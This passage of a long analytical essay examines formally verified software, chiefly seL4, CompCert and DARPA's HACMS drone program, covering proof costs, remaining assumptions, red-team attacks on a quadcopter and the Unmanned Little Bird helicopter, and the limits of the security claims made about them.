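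Larger systems also take more effort per line to verify. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If seL4's proof took 11 person-years, a specification ten times as long would take 1,100. Splitting it into ten equal modules that people could verify separately would in theory reduce that to 110, though connecting the modules would add work. Splitting a microkernel would save little of this effort because its parts depend heavily on one another.

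CompCert, the verified C compiler, shows how much a program's structure affects the work of verifying it. Its code and proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Leroy wrote it in Coq, a proof assistant that resembles Isabelle/HOL and can generate a working program from a proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it took so much less work than seL4. A compiler translates in stages, more than ten in CompCert's case, and each stage can be proved correct separately. CompCert's specification is also short, requiring only that the machine code do what the C program means. No comparably short statement describes what a kernel should do. The code CompCert produces runs 12 percent slower than GCC's at a common optimization setting.

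### The cost of changing a verified kernel

Neumann objected in the 1980s that manufacturers change their products faster than evaluators can assess them. A machine-checked proof eases this problem because a computer can recheck the whole proof after every change and identify the parts that no longer work. People still have to repair those parts, and the size of the change is a poor guide to how long that will take.

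Local optimizations that left the kernel's behavior unchanged required little proof repair, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The team once added a kernel call that runs a short sequence of existing calls. It took a day to design and write, and less than a week of one person's time to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces to the early version increased the Haskell code by 37 percent, changed another 12 percent, and required 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof work.

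After finishing the upper half of the proof, the team introduced reply capabilities, which let a program answer a request more efficiently. The new feature made up less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke invariants about capability use that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Reverification took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort.

Verification leaves the team with no implementation bugs to fix in the verified code, which the 2009 paper counts as a saving. Conventional cost estimates often leave out the cost of fixing such bugs.

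### When the assumptions fail

The 2009 proof took the compiler for granted, and the binary check later removed that assumption for some processors. Others remain:

- The assembly code is correct. It saves and restores registers when the kernel switches from one thread to another.
- The startup code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a safe state.
- The hardware behaves as its description says, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
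- Devices that can write directly to memory do not write where they should not.
- The specification means what its readers think it means.
- The part of Isabelle/HOL that checks proofs is sound. This part is small, and the team notes that anyone with doubts could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines.

The bugs that random testing found in CompCert came from two assumptions like these, one about its input stage and one about the hardware. Its developers have since repaired the input stage and proved it correct too. Fixing the hardware description required someone to compare it with the physical chip, because a proof cannot show that the two match.

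Modern processors break the confidentiality argument in a way that no correction to the C code could prevent. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose a secret program and an uncleared one take turns on the same core. The uncleared program fills the cache with its own data, waits for its next turn, and times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show where the secret program pushed that data out, and so reveal which addresses it used. Those addresses may depend on an encryption key.

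Engineers had known about this danger for decades, but the role of speculative execution was what Heiser calls an "unknown unknown" until shortly before 2019. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, so even instructions that the program never officially carried out can leak data.

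The confidentiality theorem is still valid because its model of the processor leaves out time, but for the same reason it does not rule out leaks through timing. Heiser's group has designed a defense called time protection, in which the kernel gives each program a separate part of the large shared cache, clears the small caches whenever it switches between programs, and makes every switch take the same amount of time so that its duration reveals nothing. The group found that some of the Intel and Arm processors it examined kept internal state that software could not clear. On those processors, changes to the kernel cannot close the timing channel completely.

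Assumptions have also failed in seL4 itself. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes three security defects that the developers fixed that July. The first let a program with enough authority over memory crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. The Foundation rated it critical, and it affected every earlier version, including verified ones, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct. The second could let one thread corrupt another thread's processor register. It also affected verified versions, because the proofs assume that switching between threads is correct. The third, in an unverified version for Intel-type processors, could have let attackers run their own code with full privileges.

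One of the best-known consequences of the 2009 proof was that the kernel could not crash, but for many users this was false. None of the three defects was in anything the team had proved, which matches the pattern in CompCert. For version 17.0.0, the developers responded by auditing code that the proofs do not cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported some of the problems they fixed.

### Which versions the proofs cover in 2026

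A proof applies to one version of the kernel on one type of processor. Each new type requires adapting much of the work, and verification still takes longer than writing the software, so seL4 runs on more machines than the proofs cover. The table gives the most complete set of proofs for each processor family. A dash means the seL4 Foundation lists no finished proof.

| Processor family | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary |
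|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, without the fast route for messages | – | – | – |

seL4's proofs vary by processor and configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set of 32-bit Arm proofs for only one circuit board, with support for virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic switched off. On 32-bit Arm boards with virtual machine support switched on, the proof covers only the match between code and specification. The 64-bit Arm version includes both virtual machine and floating-point support. Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that RISC-V, an open processor design, was the first 64-bit design for which the proof reached the machine code.

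On every processor, the proofs still cover only single-core operation, although a version for several cores is in progress. They also exclude startup and the hardware that restricts which memory a device can access.

Many vehicles also need a guarantee that a less important program won't take so much processor time that the one controlling the brakes misses its deadline. A newer version of seL4 lets engineers give each program a fixed budget of processor time. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by former leaders of the seL4 proof, completed the proof that this version is correct on RISC-V. The proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way.

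## The HACMS quadcopter

The air team's quadcopter, the ArduCopter, originally ran its software as a single program with no security features. In the first round of testing, according to Fisher and colleagues, the red team connected to it in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the aircraft. The radio commands were unencrypted, and Cofer and colleagues add that flooding the aircraft with messages was also a successful attack. The manufacturer had probably given reliable control priority over keeping strangers out.

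Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project history kept by the seL4 research group, lists the air team's budget as $18 million over four and a half years. Rockwell Collins shared the work with the seL4 group, Boeing, the University of Minnesota and the software company Galois. They named the rebuilt aircraft the SMACCMcopter, after the project's initials, and by the end they had written or rewritten all of its software.

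### Ivory and Tower

Galois created a language, Ivory, for the flight code. Its compiler turns a program into a restricted form of C, which an ordinary compiler then translates for the processor. Ivory prevents many common faults by giving programmers no way to write them. In the table, a pointer is a value that holds the memory address of data.

| Rule in Ivory | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| Arrays have a fixed length, and an index into an array of ten can only be 0 to 9 | Reading or writing past the end of an array |
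| No arithmetic on pointers | Computing an address outside the intended data |
| No null pointers | Following a pointer that leads nowhere |
| A function cannot return a pointer to its own temporary memory | Using memory that the program has since reused |
| A number converts only to a type that can hold all its values, unless the programmer supplies a default | Silently turning one number into another |

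Writing past the end of an array is the fault that let Kohno and Savage take over a car with a song.

Ivory's types cannot exclude every error. If the division fragment were written in Ivory, the compiler would accept it and insert a check that the divisor is not zero. It inserts similar checks for results too large to store. These checks expose errors during testing, and the team also used them with static analysis and model checking, but inserting a check does not prove that the check will always pass.

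Ivory also does not ensure that a program does the right thing. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* credits it with robustness and protection against crashes, but not with functional correctness. For example, a routine can satisfy every rule in the table and still tilt the aircraft left when it should tilt right.

Galois embedded Ivory in Haskell so that programmers could use Haskell to generate Ivory code. For example, programmers described the filter that estimates the aircraft's motion from sensor readings as matrix operations. The tools turned this into safe C nearly identical to carefully handwritten code.

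Separate pieces of Ivory code still needed glue code to pass messages, take turns and read the clock. At first the programmers wrote it by hand in C, which was tedious and brought back the risks that Ivory removes. Galois spent about four engineer-months building Tower, an extension of Ivory that generates the glue code. The programmer lists the tasks and the channels between them. In a small example from Rockwell Collins, one task computes every 100 milliseconds whether a light should be on and sends the result through a channel to a second task, which operates the light. Tower generates the code for the channel and rejects a program that sends the wrong type of data through it. Because the tasks and channels stay fixed while the aircraft runs, engineers can calculate before takeoff how much memory the software needs and whether every task will meet its deadline.

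### eChronos

The flight computer, which reads the sensors and drives the motors, was a small microcontroller without the hardware that stops one program from accessing another's memory. seL4 needs that hardware to isolate programs, so the seL4 group supplied eChronos, a real-time operating system, which schedules tasks so that urgent ones run when they need to.

The group proved that the task running on eChronos is always the highest-priority task that is ready to run. The proof covers a detailed model of eChronos, not its C code. The group used a model checker to show that the C code never performs an operation the C standard leaves undefined.

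The eChronos proof also assumes that tasks do not corrupt each other's memory or the system's. seL4's theorems hold even when the programs running on the kernel are malicious, but one faulty task on the flight computer could overwrite the scheduler. Ivory was meant to satisfy this assumption, because a program written in it cannot access memory outside its own data.

### AADL and AGREE

To reason about the whole aircraft, the team described it in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an industry standard for embedded systems. An AADL model lists the components and the connections between them, and specifies which processor each component runs on and how often it runs. It does not describe what happens inside a component. If the model has no connection between two components, no data may flow between them.

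The Trusted Build tool generated the glue code and the operating-system settings from the model, so that the system that flew would match the one the team had analyzed. Most of Trusted Build was unverified, but the red team had its source code and had found no security faults in its output by the time of Rockwell Collins's final report.

Fisher had named composition as a difficulty early in the program, and the air team's answer was a tool called AGREE. Engineers give each component a contract, which consists of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The whole system has a contract too, with assumption A and guarantee G. If component i has assumption A<sub>i</sub> and guarantee G<sub>i</sub>, AGREE tries to prove, in simplified form:

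> If A has held so far and every component has kept its guarantee G<sub>i</sub>, then every assumption A<sub>i</sub> holds, and so does G.

Engineers can then combine components without re-examining the internals of each one. Someone must still show that each component satisfies its contract, and Cofer and colleagues accept either testing or model checking for this. A system-level proof from AGREE may therefore depend on components that engineers have only tested.

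When AGREE cannot find a proof, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the guarantee fails. Rockwell Collins describes one from the helicopter, on which the team also used AGREE. The engineers wanted to prove that the aircraft enters a particular navigation mode only while a ground station has the right to navigate it. AGREE found a case in which a station with that right sends the command, then gives up the right before the software has finished changing mode. The engineers suspected that their property was wrong, because the station needed the right only when its message arrived.

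In another counterexample, an uploaded route vanished because a newer message overwrote it. The real software would have kept both messages in a queue, but the engineers had left queues out of the AGREE model. The first counterexample raised doubts about the specification and this one showed a mismatch between the model and the software, but neither revealed a definite fault in the aircraft. Either kind of error could also make a successful proof misleading.

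### A claim worked through in Resolute

Some important claims rest on several kinds of evidence, and for these the team used Resolute, a tool that builds assurance cases. An assurance case is a tree-shaped argument in which narrower claims or direct evidence support each broader claim. For example, the team claimed that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. This claim rests on two narrower ones, that the encryption works and that no command can reach the motors without passing through Decrypt, the component that decrypts and authenticates messages.

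Resolute checks the second claim against the AADL model with two rules:

- A component x receives only decrypted messages if every connection into x either carries sensor data or is a *safe* connection.
- A connection is safe if nothing can alter the messages on it and it comes either from Decrypt or from a component that itself receives only decrypted messages.

In a simplified model of the quadcopter, commands travel from the radio to Decrypt, then to a component that validates them, then to the control laws and the motors. Resolute starts at the motors and works backwards. The motors get their commands from the control laws, so Resolute has to show that nothing can alter that connection and that the control laws receive only decrypted messages. This leads back to the validating component and then to Decrypt, where the argument ends.

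In an example from Rockwell Collins, Resolute's rules count a program's memory as protected from alteration if the program runs on seL4 or if every program sharing that memory is memory-safe. The mission computer can meet the first condition, and the flight computer can meet the second.

The team also tried a model in which a safety controller could send the aircraft messages that bypassed Decrypt. The claim failed under the same rules, and Resolute marked where the argument broke down.

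The full model had seven times as many software components, and some of them sent data to each other in loops, so working backwards might never end. The team changed the method so that Resolute collects every component a message can reach before it passes through Decrypt. The claim holds if the motor controller is not among them.

The red team recommended using existing encryption methods instead of inventing one. The builders chose AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts each message and attaches a code that only someone with the key can compute. It adds 16 bytes to every message. The builders did not prove its security. Rockwell Collins observes that some off-the-shelf methods have withstood real-world attacks, although formal proofs are often missing.

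The claim has two further limits. The rule exempts sensor data, so the claim does not cover an attacker who misleads the aircraft with, for example, a false GPS signal. During demonstration flights, the quadcopter had a separate hobby radio link straight to the flight computer so that someone could take control in an emergency. This link resembles the bypass that made the claim fail in the test model, and an aircraft flying with it does not satisfy the claim as worded.

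### Phase 1: three proved properties

After 16 months the air team gave the red team a quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It could hold its altitude and heading, and had about 80 percent of the planned GPS waypoint navigation. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team had proved:

- The software is memory-safe.
- The aircraft drops every message that is unauthenticated or malformed.
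- The motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft.

Memory safety defeats the many attacks that work by corrupting a program's memory. Because of the second property, an attacker needs valid credentials, and even then can send only the fairly small set of messages the aircraft expects. An aircraft that ignored every message would also have the second property, but not the third.

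The third property is weaker than a pilot would want. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the property would still hold if an order to climb took effect a minute late. It also applies only to messages that arrive, and jamming can block them.

The red team tried for six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed. A penetration tester at DARPA called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet", which is hard to check because few unmanned aircraft of the time had faced a comparable test. The result is still a large change from the first round, when a similar team took over the original in flight.

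### Phase 2: an attacker on board

In Phase 2 the team made the quadcopter more like the helicopter. They added a second computer, the mission computer, to communicate with the ground station and direct the flight plan while the flight computer kept the aircraft stable. They also deliberately included unverified software, because designers can rarely replace everything on a real system. The unverified software was a camera program running on Linux that looked for objects of a chosen color and drew boxes around them.

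The mission computer ran seL4, with Linux confined to a virtual machine, a simulated computer like those on Digital's VAX kernel. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists four requirements for the mission computer. It had to send the flight computer only correctly authenticated commands, send it no other messages, keep the cryptographic keys secret, and stop the camera software from influencing the flight.

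The system relies mainly on its architecture to meet the four requirements. Only the cryptography component can read the keys, and only it connects to the software that sends messages to the flight computer. Linux can pass the positions of its boxes to the cryptography component but cannot access that component's memory. If seL4 enforces these boundaries and the cryptography component is correct, the four requirements hold whatever the camera software does.

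A running system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open a path that is not in the design. The seL4 group's component platform, CAmkES, generates the configuration of these objects and capabilities, along with an Isabelle/HOL proof that the configuration allows only the connections in the design. The group also proved the correctness of a model of the program that sets up the configuration at startup, but the proof does not cover the program's code.

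CAmkES also generates proofs about the glue code that carries messages between components. These proofs assume that the code at the other end is valid, so they do not apply where a component exchanges messages directly with Linux, which an attacker might control. The driver that sends messages to the flight computer was another weak point. The team wrote it by hand in C, and it handled commands after Decrypt had approved them, so authentication on the mission computer could not catch a fault in the driver.

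The link, a CAN bus of the type used in cars, carries at most eight bytes per message, so the team designed a protocol for splitting longer messages and reassembling them. By combining a model checker with manual reasoning, they showed that the protocol never gets stuck and that every message arrives, as long as the bus loses nothing.

The red team again had six weeks, this time with root access to the Linux partition. They could run any code there, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. They could not break in by radio or get out of the partition. In one test they attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was flying, and destroyed the camera program without affecting any function needed for flight. These results are useful evidence because the boundary around Linux was one of the places where the proofs were incomplete.

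The team demonstrated the difference at a Rockwell Collins site in April 2017. On both flights the attackers entered Linux through the camera's insecure Wi-Fi link. The first version of the software had a flaw that let them read memory outside the virtual machine. They found the keys and replaced them with their own, which cut off the ground station, and then landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". When they tried the same attack on the verified version, they found only blank memory. They then ran a program that copied itself until Linux and the camera software crashed, and the operator restarted both by radio within seconds. The demonstration shows how isolation works, but it is weaker evidence than the red team's six weeks, because the organizers had chosen a first version with a suitable flaw.

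### Who is in command, and the geofence

The team drew its security requirements partly from public catalogs of known attacks and software weaknesses. No requirement limited what an authorized user could order the drone to do, even if the order would crash it. Cofer and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. An operator might, for example, rather crash a drone than let an enemy capture it.

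The proofs therefore establish who commands the aircraft but don't cover whether the commands are wise. They also depend on the team's assumption that the ground station was trustworthy. In the demonstrations, the ground station was an ordinary Linux laptop. The team expected the Linux system on board the quadcopter to have vulnerabilities and confined it to a partition. But an attacker who took over the laptop could still fly the quadcopter into a wall without violating any of the three Phase 1 properties.

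Jamming the radio link was out of scope, but an attacker can also overwhelm the receiver with well-formed but unauthorized messages, because the aircraft has to examine each one before rejecting it. The team added a module that detects such a flood and lets the aircraft respond in a way that suits its mission.

Phase 3 added a geofence, a runtime monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area no matter who is in command. The geofence does not need to identify the cause of a problem, so it works the same way against an attack as against an undiscovered software error.

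Rockwell Collins describes the mechanism the team built for the helicopter, where the permitted area was a rectangle with no altitude limit. When an operator uploads a route, the software rejects it if any part falls outside the rectangle. During flight, a monitor keeps checking the aircraft's position and velocity, and if the aircraft is about to cross the boundary, the monitor makes it circle inside. The second check is necessary because in some modes the aircraft does not follow an uploaded route.

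The geofence rejects routes even from an authorized operator, which departs from the principle that such a user may order anything. It was feasible to build because "stay inside this rectangle," unlike "fly sensibly," is a short and exact specification.

A geofence also needs a correct model of how the aircraft moves. Suppose an aircraft is 200 meters from the boundary, flying straight toward it at 20 meters per second, and needs eight seconds to turn away. It will reach the boundary in ten seconds, so the monitor has to act within two. If the designers thought the turn took only five seconds, the monitor could act too late while working exactly as specified. The ground vehicle that testers drove into obstacles had this kind of error. The geofence also depends on an accurate position for the aircraft, so a false position could defeat it.

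### The DEF CON challenge

On August 6, 2021, four years after the program ended, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Hackers could do anything to the camera software and tried to get from there to the aircraft's command and control. None succeeded, according to Ray Richards, the program manager quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The quadcopter could not fly during the challenge because flight-safety rules required DARPA to disable it.

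Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group had supplied seL4, announced a week later that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively". Neither he nor Air Force Magazine reports how many people tried, how skilled they were or how long they had. The aircraft's code had been public for years, so entrants could have prepared, but nothing suggests that anyone spent six weeks on it as the red team had. The challenge let people DARPA had not hired test the design, but the red team's tests remain the stronger evidence.

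## The Unmanned Little Bird helicopter

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It first flew in 2004, eight years before HACMS began. The air team had rewritten all of the quadcopter's software but did not have the resources to do the same for the helicopter, so it had to choose which parts of a working military aircraft to replace. DARPA wanted to know whether people who had not invented the tools could use them, so Boeing's engineers did most of the work.

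### The original software and the cost of proving it

The helicopter has a mission computer and a flight computer, as does the quadcopter, which the team modeled on it. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and the flight computer ran 20,000 lines of C in a single loop that repeated 50 times a second.

In 2013 the red team broke into the helicopter's systems within an hour. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that attackers could not get in. Cofer and colleagues attribute the break-in to configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. The attackers reached the flight computer from the mission computer and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

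In principle, the team could have tried to prove all of this software correct. seL4's proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, the mission computer's program, which was ten times as long, would have taken 110 person-years, and the flight computer's program another 25. Finishing the mission computer alone within the project's four and a half years would have required about 24 proof specialists working full-time.

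This is a rough extrapolation, and the true figure could be lower or much higher. Application code may divide into separate modules more easily than a kernel does, which would reduce the work. But seL4's designers wrote their code to be proved, while Boeing's program freely used C++ features that complicate a proof, such as allocating memory while the program runs. If effort grows with the square of the specification's length, as Heiser's rule holds, the total could be ten times higher. None of these figures includes Linux, which the mission software depended on and which is far larger than that software.

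### The retrofit

Instead, the team made most of the old code unable to do serious harm, so that nobody had to prove it correct. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* calls this process a "seismic security retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an existing building against earthquakes, and divides it into four steps.

The engineers began by moving the whole mission system, Linux included, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. The old processor, a Pentium M, lacked the hardware support that seL4 needs to run virtual machines, so Boeing replaced it with an Intel Core i7. The engineers could then move functions out of the virtual machine one at a time while the rest kept working. The initial move alone did not make the helicopter more secure, because an attacker who took over Linux still controlled everything the mission computer did.

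Boeing next divided the mission program into a flight module, which handles routes and communicates with the flight computer, and a camera module. The camera module and the program that records flight data each ran in a separate virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. More partitions give stronger isolation but require more redesign and more communication between the parts, so engineers have to decide how far to divide a system.

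The third step was to move the most critical functions out of Linux. Boeing rewrote the flight module in Ivory, a memory-safe language created by Galois, and ran it directly on seL4. Two new components, also written in Ivory, stood between the radio and the rest of the system. One checked that each message came from a genuine ground station, and the other controlled what that station was allowed to do. The engineers added the authentication on the ground side with a small program between the ground station's software and its radio, so that they didn't have to change the software itself.

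The camera module and the data recorder stayed in Linux partitions that ran mostly old code. Rockwell Collins gives limited resources as one reason. The two partitions also gave the red team a place to start an attack from inside the aircraft.

Boeing's engineers had to rework the flight module's C++ before they could translate it into Ivory. They replaced dynamically sized data structures with fixed-size ones, and object-oriented features with explicit message types. The translation also introduced a new source of error, because Ivory keeps array indexes within bounds by wrapping them around. A program that tries to read position 12 in an array of ten, counting from zero, gets the value at position 2. The program cannot access memory outside the array, but it may silently use the wrong value.

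In the last phase the team turned to the flight computer. By then Boeing had moved the computer's software to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system, which doubled the code to about 40,000 lines. The engineers used Ivory to rewrite the code that steers toward waypoints and the code that handles input and output. They left the inner control loop in the original C. This loop makes the rapid corrections that keep the aircraft steady, and an attacker could reach it only through the rewritten code.

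Boeing also replaced the routine that decides whether the helicopter is on the ground or in the air. It generated the new code from a mathematical description, using a tool supplied by Carnegie Mellon University and a company called SpiralGen. The flight software makes weaker corrections on the ground, and in Boeing's simulator a helicopter went out of control when the software registered it as landed while it was in the air. The team tested the new routine only in simulation because it judged that demonstrating a compromised version near the ground was an unnecessary risk, even with a safety pilot on board.

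In the final step, the engineers assessed the whole system by working out what an attacker could do after taking control of each component. The network software was ordinary C, and an attacker who controlled it could alter or insert messages, but the authentication component would reject them. The engineers expected the camera's copy of Linux to have vulnerabilities. An attacker who exploited them could send false data to the flight module, so the module had to check everything it received.

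The two accounts of how much help Boeing needed differ in tone. Rockwell Collins credits the "unstinting support of the technology researchers", while Cofer and colleagues write of "some support". Either way, engineers from Boeing's defense business, as well as its research staff, used the tools. This is good evidence that people other than the inventors can use the tools, but not that a contractor could use them without the inventors' help.

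### Checking who may fly the aircraft

The helicopter follows STANAG 4586, a NATO standard intended to let any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. Because several stations may be in contact with one aircraft, the standard defines five levels of control.

| Level | What a ground station may do | How many stations may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive camera or other payload data indirectly | Any number |
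| 2 | Receive data directly from the aircraft | Any number |
| 3 | Control the camera or other payload | At most one |
| 4 | Navigate, except for launch and recovery | One, counting levels 4 and 5 together |
| 5 | Navigate, including launch and recovery | One, counting levels 4 and 5 together |

The first security assessment found a weakness in this scheme. If the number of stations at level 2 has no limit, sending data to all of them can use up the aircraft's radio capacity, so an aircraft that follows these rules exactly could still be open to this attack.

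The team used AGREE, its tool for reasoning about contracts between components, to check the rules for levels on the helicopter's architecture model. Every message in the protocol has a number, and in the team's property those from 800 to 999 count as navigation commands. Let m be a message's number and ℓ the level currently in force. The property was:

> If the flight module receives a message with 800 ≤ m < 1000, then ℓ ≥ 4.

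The level manager's contract, taken from the standard, lets it forward a message only if the current level permits it, which for navigation commands means level 4 or 5. In the architecture model, messages from the ground can reach the flight module only through the level manager. If the level manager satisfies its contract and seL4 blocks every path not in the model, the property follows, and no one has to examine how the flight module works.

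AGREE also proved that while the current level is 3, a valid request for a higher level takes effect within 200 milliseconds. This deadline makes the guarantee stronger than the quadcopter's, which was that a command would "eventually" reach the motors. The team had less success with four properties about navigation modes. It proved that the aircraft starts in "no mode" and never returns to it, but could not prove which modes may follow which others, because its description of the flight module was incomplete.

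These proofs rest on a model that the engineers knew to be wrong in places. For example, it assumed that no task interrupts another, although the operating system regularly switches between them. They argued that this made no difference to their results, because each task runs for a tiny fraction of the time between its turns. That is a plausible engineering judgment, but AGREE did not check it.

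The specification also departed from the NATO standard's rules on when one station may take control from another. Boeing instead let any station do so if it met the requirements for its level, and the team wrote the contract to match. The proof therefore does not show that the helicopter complies with NATO's rules.

Boeing's software also checks each station against a list of stations authorized before the mission. Cofer and colleagues include such permissions among the properties they verified with AGREE, but according to Rockwell Collins's more detailed account, the model left out the list. If so, an error in the lookup could have given a station control it should not have had without causing any proof to fail.

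### The test flights

The partly rebuilt helicopter flew on July 24, 2015, to show that the new mission software still worked in the air. The team had begun arranging permission with the Air Force Research Laboratory eight months earlier. The final demonstration took place on February 9, 2017, at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, and included two cyberattacks during flight.

The first attack came through a USB port. Military systems usually restrict these ports, but the helicopter used one to store flight data (McKenna, 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*). The red team turned a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small and cheap computer, into a fake maintenance device. When someone plugged it in, the helicopter treated it as a keyboard, and the device typed in a virus. The virus was designed to spread from the data recorder to the camera software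 and repeatedly order the camera to stow itself. The helicopter can navigate by circling a point the camera is watching, so losing the camera would force the crew to abandon the mission.

The attack worked on the original software, which had no internal barriers. On the rebuilt version, the virus could not get out of the data recorder's partition. This test went a little beyond the threat model that Fisher and colleagues describe, in which attackers have no physical access. Still, a mechanic might unknowingly plug in an infected device for an attacker who never comes near the aircraft.

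For the second attack, Boeing altered the camera software to imitate a supplier's product that someone had tampered with. When the helicopter tried to circle the camera's target, the software reported a false one on a mountain just outside the permitted area. The geofence took over and made the helicopter circle before it could cross the boundary. Isolation alone does not stop this attack, because the camera module is supposed to supply targets. A false target inside the permitted area would not have triggered the geofence.

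Both attacks were scripted, so they illustrate the defenses more than they test them. The red team's own attempts were a harder test. According to DARPA, the team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. It then received full Linux privileges inside the camera's partition, along with all the code and documentation, but could not break out of the partition on the ground or in flight.

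*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the safety pilot, whom the Federal Aviation Administration required, did not touch the controls during the February flight. DARPA says two test pilots were on board and could not tell the old and new versions apart. Their impression is evidence that the added security did not noticeably slow the aircraft's responses. But the inner control loop still used the old code, so there was little reason for the handling to change.

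The flight was less risky than DARPA suggests when it cites the team's willingness to risk the pilots' lives as proof of its confidence. The safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand, and Rockwell Collins writes that this kept the flight safe whatever changes the engineers had made to the mission software.

### What remained unproved

When the helicopter flew, its copy of seL4 did not have a complete proof. The full set of proofs applied to 32-bit Arm processors, but the new mission computer had an Intel chip, and about half the kernel's code differed between the Arm and Intel versions. The seL4 group was adapting the proof to 64-bit Intel-type processors as an extension of HACMS, but in September 2017, seven months after the flight, the step from the executable specification to the C code still depended on unproved assumptions. Rockwell Collins writes that verification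 had removed the kernel's software from the helicopter's "attack surface", the parts open to attack, but the evidence available at the time did not support that claim for this processor. The kernel was probably still much more reliable than an ordinary one, since it shared a design and much of its code with the verified version.

The team kept VxWorks, which had no proof, because seL4 did not run on the flight computer's PowerPC processor. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer had no direct contact with the outside world, and anything sent from the ground had to pass through the mission computer. The old inner loop depended on the same protection. An attacker who had captured the flight module, which linked the mission computer to the flight computer, would not have had to get past a verified kernel to reach the controls.

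Most of the Trusted Build tool, which generates the code connecting the components, was also unverified, and during development it caused a fault of the kind HACMS was meant to eliminate. An Ivory function was written to clear a 300-byte block of memory, but Trusted Build had generated a separate description of the block that reserved only 67 bytes. The function wrote 300 zeros, overwrote the address from which the processor was to continue, and crashed the program. Attackers often exploit errors like this to run their own code. Each tool's output matched its own description of the block, but nothing checked that the two descriptions agreed.

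The tool also did not generate every connection in the architecture model. Programmers had to make the code match the model by hand for the network links from the mission computer to the ground station and to the flight computer.

Nobody had proved that the helicopter as a whole was secure. The proofs covered the kernel on some processors, the configuration of components, and one way for components to call each other. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that these proofs were connected informally to the security analysis of the whole system. According to the paper, an overall theorem is feasible, but only for systems whose security depends mainly on which components can communicate. The approach becomes less useful when security depends on the behavior of many large components, or when the connections change while the system runs.

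### What the red team concluded, and what DARPA later claimed

Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which covers all the vehicles. The team concluded that the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack", to a degree it had rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed in the final phase.

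This is strong praise from people whose job was to break the vehicles, but it is carefully qualified. The phrase "most forms of attack" allows for exceptions, and the list of faults the team did not find applies only to verified components.

McKenna reports that Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins made a broader claim at a 2017 briefing, saying the team had "proofs of correctness that the systems that we built do not have vulnerabilities" that an attacker could exploit. No such proof existed for either aircraft. DARPA also writes that the attackers in the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". That guarantee would have required correct hardware, a correct configuration and a complete proof for the Intel version of the kernel, but the proof was missing.

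DARPA also says the system has "yet to be successfully hacked". This may be true, but its value as evidence depends on how often and how hard people have tried to hack the system. The later test DARPA names, the DEF CON challenge, used the quadcopter.

The red team's failure shows that security improved greatly. Roger Schell had warned in the 1970s that attackers who fail may lack skill or imagination. Lack of skill is a poor explanation here, because the red team had broken into the original helicopter within an hour but failed against the rebuilt one with far more time, all the source code and a foothold on board.

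The red team's failure to break in is much weaker evidence that no way in remained. If a team of this quality has probability p of breaking in during one assessment, the chance that it fails three times in a row, once for each phase of HACMS, is (1 − p)<sup>3</sup>. Even if p were as high as 63 percent, three failures would happen about one time in 20. The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the three assessments as independent tests of the same system, and the software changed between them.

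A red team can miss defects like the kernel crash on 32-bit Arm processors, which was among those the seL4 developers fixed in July 2026. The quadcopter's mission computer had such a processor, so the defect was almost certainly present when the red team attacked from inside that computer's Linux partition. The partition may not have had the authority needed to trigger the defect, but the red team did not report it, and it lay in code that the proofs assumed was correct.

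## The MQ-9 Reaper and the spread of HACMS methods since 2017

In June 2025, eight years after the Little Bird's final demonstration, DARPA and the US Air Force announced a trial of formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper, an aircraft already in service. General Atomics builds the Reaper, a large armed drone that crews fly from the ground. The trial was the first of four joint projects through which DARPA hoped to persuade the armed services to adopt tools from HACMS and its successor programs.

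The original plan was for military contracts to require such tools by then without DARPA's encouragement. The record of who paid for the tools and who later used them is the main evidence on whether military demand produces generally useful methods.

### Who paid for what

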